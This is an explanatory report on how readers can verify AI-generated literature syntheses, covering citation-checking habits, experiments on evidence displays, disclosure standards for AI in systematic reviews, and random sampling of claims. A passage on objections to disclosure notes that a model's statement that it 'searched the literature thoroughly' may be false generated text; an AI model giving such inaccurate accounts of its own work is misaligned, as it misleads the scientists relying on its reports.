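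Scientists also have more to lose from believing a wrong answer. Participants lost a few pence at most, while a scientist may repeat the error in a paper under their own name. That should make scientists check citations more, but it is hard to say how much more, because most of the evidence on their habits is self-reported.

*GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, recruited through social media and emails to authors and reviewers from AI and computer security conferences. Of the 75 who answered questions about their use of AI tools, 13 (17%) said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them. With so few respondents, the true share among similar researchers could be from about 10% to 27%, and it may be higher if people are reluctant to admit the habit. The answers also seem inconsistent, since 87% reported verifying references but 41% said they paste reference records into their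 papers unchecked. These researchers had reason to be careful, as 31 of the 75 AI users said they come across invented references often or very often.

Careless citing is older than AI. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original. They based this on how identical misprints spread from paper to paper. But an author can read a paper closely and still copy a faulty reference to it from somewhere else. *GhostCite* found the same wrong title in 16 papers, which probably came from the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers.

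*Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports interviews with people who work with the evidence behind new drugs, five of whom described checking AI output against the original papers or other tools. One of the five had largely replaced manual searching with AI. Another had stopped using AI to find literature after it invented too many sources. Several found summaries hard to verify when the tool didn't link its claims to passages in the sources.

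Usage logs avoid the problem of self-reporting. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed 258,935 queries to Asta, a research assistant from Ai2. Asta's report-writing tool shows an excerpt from the source when a user clicks on a citation. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% in relative terms between a user's first and fourth queries. In Asta's paper-search tool, clicks to papers fell by 24% over the same period, as users relied more on the generated summaries in the results. Experience with a tool may therefore lead people to look at more excerpts or open fewer papers, depending on what the tool shows them.

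### What the presence of a citation tells a reader

A citation should increase trust in a claim only if the tool cites sources for true claims more often than for false ones. Suppose 70 of the 100 claims in a synthesis are true. If the tool attaches citations to 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, a cited claim still has a 70% chance of being true. If it attaches them to still 90% of the true claims but only 60% of the false ones, then 63 true claims and 18 false ones have citations, and the chance rises to 78%. A deep-research tool that puts a citation on nearly every sentence is closer to the first case.

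When the tool has searched for its sources, a reader can also infer from a citation that the work probably exists. The citation is much weaker evidence that the work supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that a working link often leads to a page that lacks the facts. A second or third citation for the same claim adds little unless somebody has checked that those sources support it too.

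Citations are useful mainly because somebody can check them, and that is more likely to happen with a published review than with an AI synthesis. If a review has 100 readers and each has an independent 2% chance of checking a particular citation, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. An AI synthesis often has only one reader, so if she doesn't check a citation, nobody will.

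## Which displays of evidence help readers catch errors?

Readers who rarely follow links will often look at evidence that a tool places beside a claim. In one experiment, short passages copied from the source helped people catch errors about as well as the full article did, and in less time. People who instead saw a language model's explanation accepted more than half of the false answers. Nearly all the evidence on such displays comes from members of the public. In the one experiment with researchers, a detailed display lowered their trust in the model but didn't change how much of its text they kept.

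### Article, passages or explanation

Irons and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 people in the US to check answers that an AI system had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as the location of the study and its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were false. The team created these by asking a model for plausible wrong answers and editing them to match the true ones in format and detail. For example, in the article about a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, the false location was Alberta, Canada.

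Each participant saw one of three displays, with 54 people in each group. Only the first group could open the full article. The second group saw the three paragraphs that a standard keyword-ranking method scored as most relevant to the answer, and the third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (correct judgements only) | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
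| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as true | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False answers accepted (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| True answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and the three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. Their acceptance rates differed much more. The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, whereas a perfect judge would have accepted 70%.

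### How similar accuracy hides different mistakes

The last two rows of the table are a derivation from the two rows above them. Let *f* be the share of false answers that people accept, and *t* the share of true answers that they accept. If 70% of the answers are true and 30% are false, then

accepted = 0.7*t* + 0.3*f*

judged correctly = 0.7*t* + 0.3(1 − *f*).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *t* and leaves

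*f* = (accepted − judged correctly + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the full article, this is (0.715 − 0.857 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.19 for passages and 0.60 for explanations. Adding the two equations gives *t*, which is 91% with the article, 84% with passages and 98% with explanations.

These figures are approximate, because 30% is an average and the team excluded some responses. If the actual share of false answers in a group was between 25% and 35%, the explanation group accepted 58% to 61% of them, the article group 22% to 30%, and the passage group 13% to 24%. In the team's own test on the false answers, the explanation group was also significantly worse at detecting them than either of the other groups. The advantage of passages over the full article is less certain.

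Overall accuracy hides the difference because it counts accepting a false answer and rejecting a true one equally. Out of 100 answers, people with the article would accept about 8 false ones and reject 6 true ones, for a total of 14 mistakes. People with passages would accept 6 false answers and reject 11 true ones, for a total of 17, and people with explanations would accept 18 and reject 1, for a total of 19. These totals are close together, but if a scientist copied the accepted answers into a manuscript, 11% of them would be false with the article, 9% with passages and 21% with explanations.

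If the tool were more accurate, with only 5% of its answers false, and people accepted true answers and rejected false ones at the same rates, the explanation group would judge about 95% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for the article group and 84% for the passages group. But the explanation group would still miss 60% of the errors.

Explanations are faster to check than the article, but they would not help readers catch more errors per hour. At the measured times and a 30% error rate, an hour of checking would expose about 17 false answers with either the article or explanations, and about 26 with passages. However, people using passages would also reject about 12 true answers an hour, compared with 5 for the article.

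Irons and colleagues explain the result with research on older automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become complacent when it also recommends a decision. The passages only provided information, while the explanation gave reasons for a verdict. Participants who saw the explanation trusted it no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group.

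The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage, though. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes disputed the answer in its output anyway. They also told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, so participants had some reason to treat a justification as a check. A model that neutrally judges whether the evidence supports an answer would probably mislead people less, depending on its error rate. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the evidence, so the results describe people who look at what the tool shows them.

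### Answers that combine several parts of a text

Some answers were short facts, such as the location of the study or the technology it used. Others were lists or summaries, such as the threats to the animal or the recommended actions. Readers' accuracy in judging the short facts didn't depend on the display. The lists and summaries were harder for everyone, and the article group judged them more accurately than the explanation group did. The article group also did better than the passage group, but that difference could be due to chance.

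The explanation group accepted the most of these complex answers, followed by the article group and then the passage group. Irons and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but the pattern is plausible. Three paragraphs may not contain everything in a summary, and people seem to reject what they can't confirm. Participants could only mark an answer with a tick or a cross, so they had no way to mark it as unsettled.

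Many claims in a literature synthesis are harder to check because they combine findings from several places in a paper or from several papers. If the displayed passages confirm only part of such a claim, the reader should open the full text, if possible, before discarding the claim.

### Explanations beside the evidence

An explanation seems to do less harm when the evidence is next to it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI system judged each claim true or false and was wrong half the time. Participants decided whether to use its verdict or do more research, and they could open two source documents in the same window with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

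Participants relied on 35.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised specific parts of the documents, which may have helped people notice when the model had misread them. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

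About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. That is far more reading than in the studies where people had to follow links to other websites. But explanations replaced some of this reading. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents themselves reduced errors.

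Adding an explanation to the evidence may also bring little benefit. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, 2024) reports that people who saw both search results and a model's explanation did no better than people who saw search results alone. Contrasting explanations reduced overreliance but didn't significantly outperform a search engine. The models in that study are now old. Newer ones may explain more accurately, but their wrong explanations may also be more convincing.

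The crowdworkers in *Show me the evidence* also wanted to know where the documents came from. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics. A literature tool should therefore show the journal, year and type of study beside each passage, because a precise number from a weak study could otherwise seem more reliable than it is.

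### Links, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations in chatbot replies. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a chatbot. Half the replies were right. Each reply came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

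| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made participants agree more with both right and wrong answers. Adding links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, participants' accuracy was 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with links, and 51.5% with both an explanation and links.

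Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When people clicked on a link beside a wrong answer, they reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't click. People chose when to click, so the gap may partly reflect who was more careful or already suspicious.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Many citations in deep-research reports lead to pages that lack the facts they are cited for, and the experiment can't show how people would handle such citations.

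People were also more cautious when a reply contradicted itself, as three of the 12 wrong explanations did. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradicting replies and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Looking for contradictions is one of the few checks a reader can make without sources, but most participants who saw a self-contradicting reply still accepted the answer.

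### Confidence labels and source labels

A label is easier to display than a passage, but it gives the reader no evidence to inspect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator.

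Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the ratings were 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low, even though the researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

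The choice between labels, percentages and source icons mattered little, and its effect on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is unsurprising, because they no longer needed a clue. The confidence scores in the experiment carried no information, so it doesn't show that accurate scores are useless. Participants also gave opinions of a static picture and had no decision to make.

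The same researchers interviewed eight people, aged 16 to 29, about what a confidence score means. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the reply was right, while others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A tool that displays "85%" beside a claim should state whether the number refers to the truth of the claim or to its support in the cited paper. The interviewees also preferred excerpts to links alone, because excerpts showed which part of the answer came from the source and took less effort to check.

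### Matching claims to evidence

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed display, *PaperTrail*, and tested it with researchers. PaperTrail splits both a chatbot's answer and the source papers into separate claims, then matches them so the reader can see which claims in the answer have support. A side panel lists relevant claims from the papers, in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it omits them. A bar shows the share of these claims that the answer covers.

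The participants were 26 NASA researchers and engineers, most of whom used language models daily or weekly. Each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface. The first draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the second defended one of those papers against likely criticism from reviewers. The simpler interface also displayed evidence, showing the matching source text word for word when a participant clicked a highlighted sentence in a chatbot answer. The study therefore tests what claim matching adds to showing source passages.

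Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail, compared with 4.22 with the simpler interface. The team measured reliance by how little participants changed the draft:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced / words in the longer version).

The reliance score is the share of a draft's words that a participant kept, ignoring common words such as "the" and changes to word endings. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, a difference that could easily be chance.

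Martin-Boyle and colleagues mainly blame the effort of using the display. They had asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and more than half mentioned time pressure. The system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. Some people found the three panels cluttered on a laptop, and usability ratings fell from 5.05 to 4.48. One participant reported depending on the AI more because time was short. The team also suggests that some people left the draft unchanged because they expected PaperTrail to alert them to problems.

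The design of the task may have contributed too. PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, not in the draft participants were editing. To correct the draft, they had to ask a relevant question, study the marked answer and apply what they had learned.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of errors caught. Changing "all patients" to "some patients" can fix a serious overstatement with one word, while rewriting a paragraph for style corrects no errors. The team didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so PaperTrail may have helped people find errors without making them edit more. With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. Perhaps people using PaperTrail judged particular claims instead of relying on their general opinion of the model, although a sample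 of 26 is too small to be sure.

The markings can be wrong. In tests on two existing data sets, PaperTrail's method recovered 62% and 88% of the listed claims. If it misses a claim in a paper, it can't show that the answer omitted that claim, and it may mark a sentence based on the claim as unsupported. The researchers acknowledge that users can't easily tell these mistakes from real errors by the model.

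### What each display can reveal

None of these experiments tested every display against every kind of error. The table combines their results with what each display contains.

| Display | Fabricated source | Misread source | Lost context | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Visible to readers who open it | Visible only after reading the source | Visible only after reading the source | Not visible |
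| Confidence score | At best a reason to check | At best a reason to check | At best a reason to check | Not visible |
| Model's explanation | Unreliable without the source | Often hidden by a convincing argument | Depends on what the model mentions | Depends on what the model mentions |
| Copied passages | Visible if the reader can trace the passage | Usually visible for simple facts | Visible only if the passages include it | Mostly not visible |
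| Full article | Visible | Visible | Visible to a careful reader | Visible only for findings in that article |
| Matched claims | Visible if each claim links to a real paper | Marked, with some false alarms | Visible if the method extracts the condition as a claim | Marked only for papers in the collection |

Readers can use quoted passages to detect a fabricated source only if software copies the passages from the document, as it did in the CSIRO experiment. A model that generates a quotation from memory can fabricate both the quotation and the reference.

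Passages are particularly prone to losing context. In the invented trial described earlier, standing desks reduced back pain after 12 weeks but not after a year. A search for text similar to "standing desks reduce back pain" would probably return the 12-week result. The reader would see a real passage that supports the claim and might accept the claim with more confidence. The false answers in the CSIRO experiment were mostly plain substitutions, such as the wrong country or the wrong technology, so it provides little evidence about errors of this kind. A tool could reduce the problem by also searching for exceptions and contrary results and displaying those passages.

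Researchers may notice such gaps more often than the public does because they know which conditions usually matter in their field. Irons and colleagues expect professionals who compile data would also be less inclined to accept a model's explanation. The PaperTrail study can't confirm either point because it excluded people who already knew the four papers well and didn't count the errors participants caught.

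## What should tools and authors disclose?

A reader can judge the claims in a synthesis from passages and links, but only the tool's developer or an AI-assisted review's author can supply the information needed to judge what the search missed or how often the tool is wrong. Reporting standards for systematic reviews already cover much of this information. Their main gaps are the passage behind each claim and the variation between runs.

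### What each disclosure lets a reader estimate

Suppose a deep-research tool writes a report on whether creatine supplements improve memory in people over 60, and attaches this invented note:

- Sources: PubMed and Semantic Scholar, searched on 3 November 2026
- Queries: 14, listed in full
- Works found: 620, of which the tool discarded 580, each with a reason
- Works read: 40, of which 22 in full and 18 as abstracts only
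- Works cited: 25, with the supporting passage for each claim
- Model: name and version
- Repeat runs: two, with 15 of the 25 cited works appearing in all three runs
- Measured errors: of 400 claims in earlier reports on nutrition, 60 had no support in the cited source

The indexes searched and the date of the search limit what the tool could have found. A reader who knows ten relevant trials can check whether they are in the two indexes. If two of the trials are in neither, the tool could have found at most eight of the ten, and searching a psychology database would be worthwhile.

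The queries show what the tool searched for. If all 14 contain "memory" and none contains "cognition", the tool has probably missed trials that reported only a general cognitive score. A reader who sees queries such as "creatine memory benefits" would also know that the selection may favour positive results.

A reader can use the discarded works to estimate how many relevant papers the tool found but left out. Suppose she reads the titles and abstracts of 50 of the 580 discarded works, chosen at random, and finds 2 relevant. That suggests the tool discarded about 2/50 × 580 = 23 relevant papers, nearly as many as the report cites. The range is wide, from about 3 to 80, but even the rough figure is a good reason to check why the tool discarded papers.

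Abstracts often omit doses, side effects and details of the method, so claims about these deserve more suspicion if they rest on one of the 18 papers for which the tool read only the abstract. Readers can check the wording of individual claims against the supporting passages.

The repeat runs show how much of the selection was due to chance. Ten of the 25 cited works were missing from at least one other run, so a conclusion that rests on one of them might not have appeared in another run. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a tool can miss the same paper or make the same mistake every time.

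The model's name and version help a reader decide whether a published error rate applies to the tool in use, but they aren't enough, as Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026) explain in *GUEST*, their guidelines for using AI in systematic reviews. Companies announce new models, but they can change safety filters, hidden instructions or the software that reads PDFs without notice, sometimes daily. The date of the run is therefore worth recording too.

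The measured error rate gives the reader a starting estimate of *p*, the chance that a claim is wrong. Here it is 60/400, or 15%, with a range of about 12% to 19%. If the developer had found 6 errors in 40 claims, the rate would also be 15%, but the range would be about 6% to 30%. Readers can't see this difference unless the number of claims checked is reported with the percentage.

### Why accuracy alone can mislead

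The denominator matters even more for screening, the step in which a tool decides which papers are relevant. Most candidates are irrelevant, so a tool can be right nearly all the time while losing most of the papers that matter. Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidates are relevant:

| | Relevant papers kept | Relevant papers rejected | Irrelevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
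| Reject everything | 0 | 40 | 0 | 960 | 96.0% |
| Tool A | 16 | 24 | 10 | 950 | 96.6% |
| Tool B | 38 | 2 | 60 | 900 | 93.8% |

Tool A has the highest accuracy but misses 60% of the relevant papers. Tool B misses 5% but includes 60 irrelevant papers, which a person can discard later.

The first four columns form a confusion matrix. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend that researchers always publish these counts, because readers can calculate any other measure from them. They also recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the tool's decisions and the correct ones. It is about 0.48 for tool A and 0.58 for tool B, so it ranks B higher, which is the more useful order. A weighted version penalizes a lost paper more than an unnecessary one.

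In one evaluation of 9,695 articles, the share of relevant studies that the best language model missed depended heavily on the measure used to choose it. The model with the best accuracy missed 63.3%. The best model by the Matthews coefficient missed 43.9%, and the best by the weighted version of that coefficient missed 5.8%. A developer who advertises only a screening tool's accuracy therefore tells readers almost nothing about how many relevant studies it misses.

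### Why an average may not fit the reader's question

An error rate describes the questions in the test. Suppose a developer checks 800 claims about cardiology, of which 10% are wrong, and 200 about soil science, of which 40% are wrong. The overall error rate is 16%. A soil scientist who relied on it would expect 8 errors in a report with 50 claims, but the likely number is 20. Error rates can also vary within a field, because exact figures are harder to report correctly than general findings, and because some questions have a large literature while others have only a few small studies.

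Developers should therefore report rates separately by field and type of claim, with the number of claims behind each. Smaller groups give less certain rates, which limits how finely developers can divide a test. Flemyng (2025), a joint position statement by four organisations that publish systematic reviews, advises reviewers to have more confidence in a tool when the test material resembles their own topic. A tool tested only on English-language or open-access papers may suit one review and not another. If the match is doubtful, reviewers may need to pilot the tool on their own material first.

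A test can also overstate performance if the model has already seen the answers. Many evaluations measure how well a tool reproduces the decisions of a published review, which may be in the model's training data. Kitchenham and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 papers that evaluated language models for selecting studies. Among those that used published reviews as the standard, only one reported using reviews that could not have been in the training data. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare this to a medical student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam. A score of 68% without cheating is better evidence of what a student knows. Testing a tool during a new review, before anyone has published the answers, reduces the problem.

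Even with a well-matched error rate, a reader can't tell whether the tool is good enough. Thomas and Hair note in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that researchers have not agreed on an acceptable level of performance. Human error rates are one point of comparison. According to the joint position statement, one person screening abstracts alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study.

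### What existing standards require

PRISMA is the most widely used reporting standard for systematic reviews, and *PRISMA-S* is its extension for literature searches. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) developed the extension by reducing 405 possible items from 61 sources to 16 through three surveys of experts, a conference and public comment. Authors who follow it name every database and platform, copy each search strategy exactly as run, and give the date of the last search and the number of records from each source. They also report any limits on the search, such as language, and how they removed duplicates.

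This works well for a conventional database search, which returns every record that matches the query. An AI tool typically ranks papers by relevance and keeps the top few hundred, so another researcher who copies the query may get a different list. Authors also often fall short of the standard. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite evidence that only 64% of reviews with a librarian co-author included reproducible searches.

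PRISMA-trAIce covers AI more directly. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, Moenck and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a 14-item checklist, although the paper's table lists 17 items. Under the checklist, authors report the full prompts, the settings, the material they gave the tool, the share of its output that people checked, and how they resolved disagreements. A flow diagram shows the number of papers excluded by AI separately from the number excluded by people.

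Despite its name, PRISMA-trAIce is not an official PRISMA standard. Moher, Page and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA-trAIce*, write as members of the PRISMA Executive that they do not endorse the checklist, because its developers, Holst and colleagues, did not follow the required consensus process and gave little information about how they chose the items. Holst and colleagues had argued that a process lasting several years could produce a guideline that was already out of date. The Executive's members object mainly to how the checklist was developed and to its use of the PRISMA name, so review authors can still find the items useful, but they should not describe a review as PRISMA-compliant because it follows this checklist. The Executive's members are developing official guidance on AI.

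RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) is a collection of three papers with advice for reviewers, developers and others. The first version appeared in September 2024 and the third on 13 March 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)*. Thomas and Hair report that the team has submitted the collection to the journal *Research Synthesis Methods*.

In their joint position statement, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence support the aims of RAISE. The four organizations require their authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how strong the evidence is. The declaration must include the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, the evidence that it is suitable, its limitations, and any interest the authors have in it. Authors generally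 don't need to declare help with spelling or grammar. The organizations also call on developers to publish how their tools work, their full test results, and the tools' known strengths, limitations and biases.

GUEST, from July 2026, contains 51 recommendations, 23 of them specific to systematic reviews. The software engineering researchers who wrote it call it preliminary and based it largely on thought experiments and their own experience. They advise reviewers to use AI only as a check on human work when synthesizing qualitative findings or assessing the quality of evidence. They consider a review written by an AI tool equivalent, at best, to an expert's opinion.

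| Disclosure | PRISMA-S | PRISMA-trAIce | Joint position statement | GUEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases and dates | Yes | Through PRISMA | Through PRISMA or similar | Through PRISMA or similar |
| Queries or prompts | Full search strategies | Full prompts | Prompts, where practical | Final prompts and how authors developed them |
| Works found and discarded | Number found in each source | Exclusions by AI and by people | Through PRISMA or similar | Through PRISMA or similar |
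| Full text or abstract | No item | Material given to the tool | No item | Input for complex tasks |
| Passage behind each claim | No item | No item | No item | No item |
| Model version | No item | Yes | Yes, with date | Yes, with date |
| Variation between runs | No item | No item | No item | No item |
| Measured error rates | No item | Yes | Evidence from evaluations | Full counts for screening |

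The two rows are probably empty because these standards are for teams who read the studies themselves and take responsibility for every sentence. A deep-research report has no such team behind it. RAISE comes closest to filling one of the rows, since Thomas and Hair list response stability among the things developers of language-model tools should consider. Of the two, the passages are probably the more valuable addition for an AI literature synthesis, because they are direct evidence of whether each source supports its claim.

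### What authors report in practice

*Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 reviews with a dedicated statement about AI use. Only two gave their prompts, and another two described in general terms what the language model does.

These numbers look worse than they are, because 173 of the reviews used the tools only for writing, such as proofreading. A reader loses little by not seeing a prompt that asked for better grammar. The other 15 reviews are more worrying, because only one gave either its prompts or a description of the model. That review had used ChatGPT to generate statistical code. The sample is small, and the search dates from May 2025, before most of the standards on AI existed.

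The statements about how authors had checked the AI's output were also largely uniform. Publishers often require an AI statement, and authors can easily copy standard wording to meet the requirement. This would be harder if a form required them to report how many outputs they checked and how many were wrong. The study does not cover undisclosed use, because every review in it included a statement, either voluntarily or because one was required.

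### What the tools show

Elicit is more open about how it screens papers than about how it chooses which papers to screen. Its screening table shows whether each paper meets each criterion. The tool combines the results into a score and sets the cut-off itself, but users can overrule its decisions. Lau and Golder found Elicit's initial choice of 500 papers less transparent and less reproducible than a conventional database search.

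In their test, most of the missing studies were lost at the opaque step, so a user who inspected every row of the table could have recovered at most 27% of them. Elicit's current, higher limit should make more of the decisions visible, but a table with tens of thousands of rows is too long for anyone to read.

Developers can use Anthropic's Citations API to build tools that link a sentence in an answer to the exact characters the model cites in a supplied text document. Such a tool can show the reader the cited passage without asking the model to reproduce it from memory. The link establishes that the passage exists, but the passage may not support the sentence. The API also does not reveal papers that the developer never supplied.

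OpenScholar is more open than most tools because its developers have released the code and the collection of papers it searches. Outside researchers can check whether a paper was available to the tool and repeat the search on the same collection. Few readers will do this themselves, but they benefit if others do and publish the results.

Deep-research products differ in how much of the search they show, and even an activity history like ChatGPT's is only a partial log. To estimate what a synthesis omits, a reader would also need to see which results the tool discarded and why.

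Organisations that publish reviews may push for fuller disclosure. Cochrane reports that its joint AI Methods Group is defining disclosure frameworks for developers and exploring standards for acceptable accuracy.

### Rules of archives, conferences and journals

arXiv no longer accepts unpublished review papers in computer science, saying that many contain AI-generated text. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning with two detection methods. AI-generated text was more common in reviews than in other papers, but the rule affects only about one in seven AI-generated papers because the rest are not reviews. The field of computers and society could also lose half of its papers under the rule.

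In October 2026, arXiv also began limiting authors to two submissions a month. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up. The limit applies to careful authors too, which Gooding (2026) describes as a matter of debate. Neither rule shows whether a particular paper's references are real.

Conferences can reject papers that contain fabricated references, as ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced it would for its 2026 meeting. This penalty works only if someone notices the fabrications, and current screening misses most of them. Routinely checking that every reference exists would probably deter more authors than a harsher penalty that few expect to face.

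Journals' rules mostly concern responsibility and disclosure. Kitchenham and colleagues found six papers with general guidelines on AI in academic research. The common rules are that people remain accountable and review the AI's output, that AI cannot be an author, and that authors report any use beyond editing. Most of the six also rule out using AI to create citations. Computer science conferences have similar rules, apart from a ban on AI in peer review. An author who pastes in an unchecked AI reference list would break several of these rules even if every reference were real.

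### Objections to disclosure

Few readers need the whole log, which answers the most practical objection, that logs are too long for a busy scientist to read with every report. The invented creatine note takes less than a minute to read, and a reader who doubts one claim can check the log entries behind it. Independent evaluators can study full logs for everyone else.

Disclosure may also change less than its supporters hope, since researchers who used PaperTrail kept as much of the AI's text as those who used a simpler display. This is a reason to put the most useful numbers first and make the rest searchable.

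More seriously, the displayed account may not match what the system did. Kitchenham and colleagues note that the major chatbots usually show a curated explanation instead of their internal reasoning. A model's statement that it "searched the literature thoroughly" is generated text and could be false. A log that software records as each query goes out is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's description. Readers can also test parts of the log by rerunning a query or opening one of the listed papers. The log can't show why the model selected one paper over another, but readers don't need to know that to estimate omissions.

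Copyright can prevent a tool from displaying long passages of a paywalled paper, but it seldom prevents the other disclosures, such as queries, dates, counts and error rates. Where a tool can't show a passage, it can give the DOI and the page or section so that a reader or colleague with a subscription can find it quickly. A reader with no access at all still can't check the passage, so the measured error rate matters most for them.

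Companies also have commercial reasons to guard their methods, but they can disclose most of what a reader needs without revealing them. Elicit can keep its ranking formula private and still let users see the papers it selected. Lau and Golder exported all 500 candidates for each question to a spreadsheet and used them to work out where the missing studies had gone. Outsiders can measure error rates the same way, without knowing how the tool works.

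When a company discloses too little for such a test, reviewers can decline to use its product. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise them to consider this if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, there is no way to audit the output, or the developer doesn't answer questions. They also list concerns about performance claims based only on the developer's own tests. An individual scientist has less bargaining power than Cochrane, but she can apply the same rule to the claims that matter most to her work.

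## How many claims must be checked, and how?

When a developer publishes no error rate, a reader can estimate one by checking some of a report's claims against their sources. Checking thirty claims is enough to expose a bad report, but not to show that a report is almost entirely correct.

### Why the sample must be random

People who check only a few claims tend to pick the first ones, the suspicious ones or those with a free PDF. Suppose a report contains 40 general background claims, 2 of them wrong, and 80 specific findings, 24 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 26/120, or 22%. The background usually comes first, so someone who checks the first ten claims will probably find no errors and think the report is excellent. Someone who checks only suspicious claims will find more errors but learn little about the rest.

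The safer method is to number the claims and use a random number generator to choose which to check. A sentence with two findings counts as two claims. Picking ten papers at random and checking every claim that cites them would mean opening fewer papers, but one misread paper can make several claims wrong. Checking thirty claims from ten papers therefore usually gives the reader less information than checking thirty drawn individually, and the formulas below don't apply to a sample chosen by paper.

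Some of the chosen sources will be behind a paywall, and replacing them with free papers would leave only free papers in the sample. Financial auditors have the same problem with missing documents, and PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for audit sampling, gives them a better rule. The auditor counts the missing item as an error and checks whether that would change the conclusion. If it wouldn't, the auditor doesn't need to find the item.

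### What a clean sample shows

Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong. In a long report, the chance that *n* random claims are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean sample, the reader wants the highest value of *p* that is still believable. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

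*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* uses this formula for side effects that don't occur in a small trial. For 30 claims, 0.05^(1/30) is 0.905, so the bound is 9.5%. If 9.5% of the claims were wrong, 30 random ones would all be right only one time in 20. Getting the bound under 5% takes 59 claims, all correct, and getting it under 1% takes 299. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give 3/*n* as a shortcut, which is close enough for most purposes.

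To keep the bound under 5% with one failure, the reader must check 93 claims instead of 59. Drawing a second sample because the first one failed is cheating, since two attempts nearly double the chance that a report with a 5% error rate will pass.

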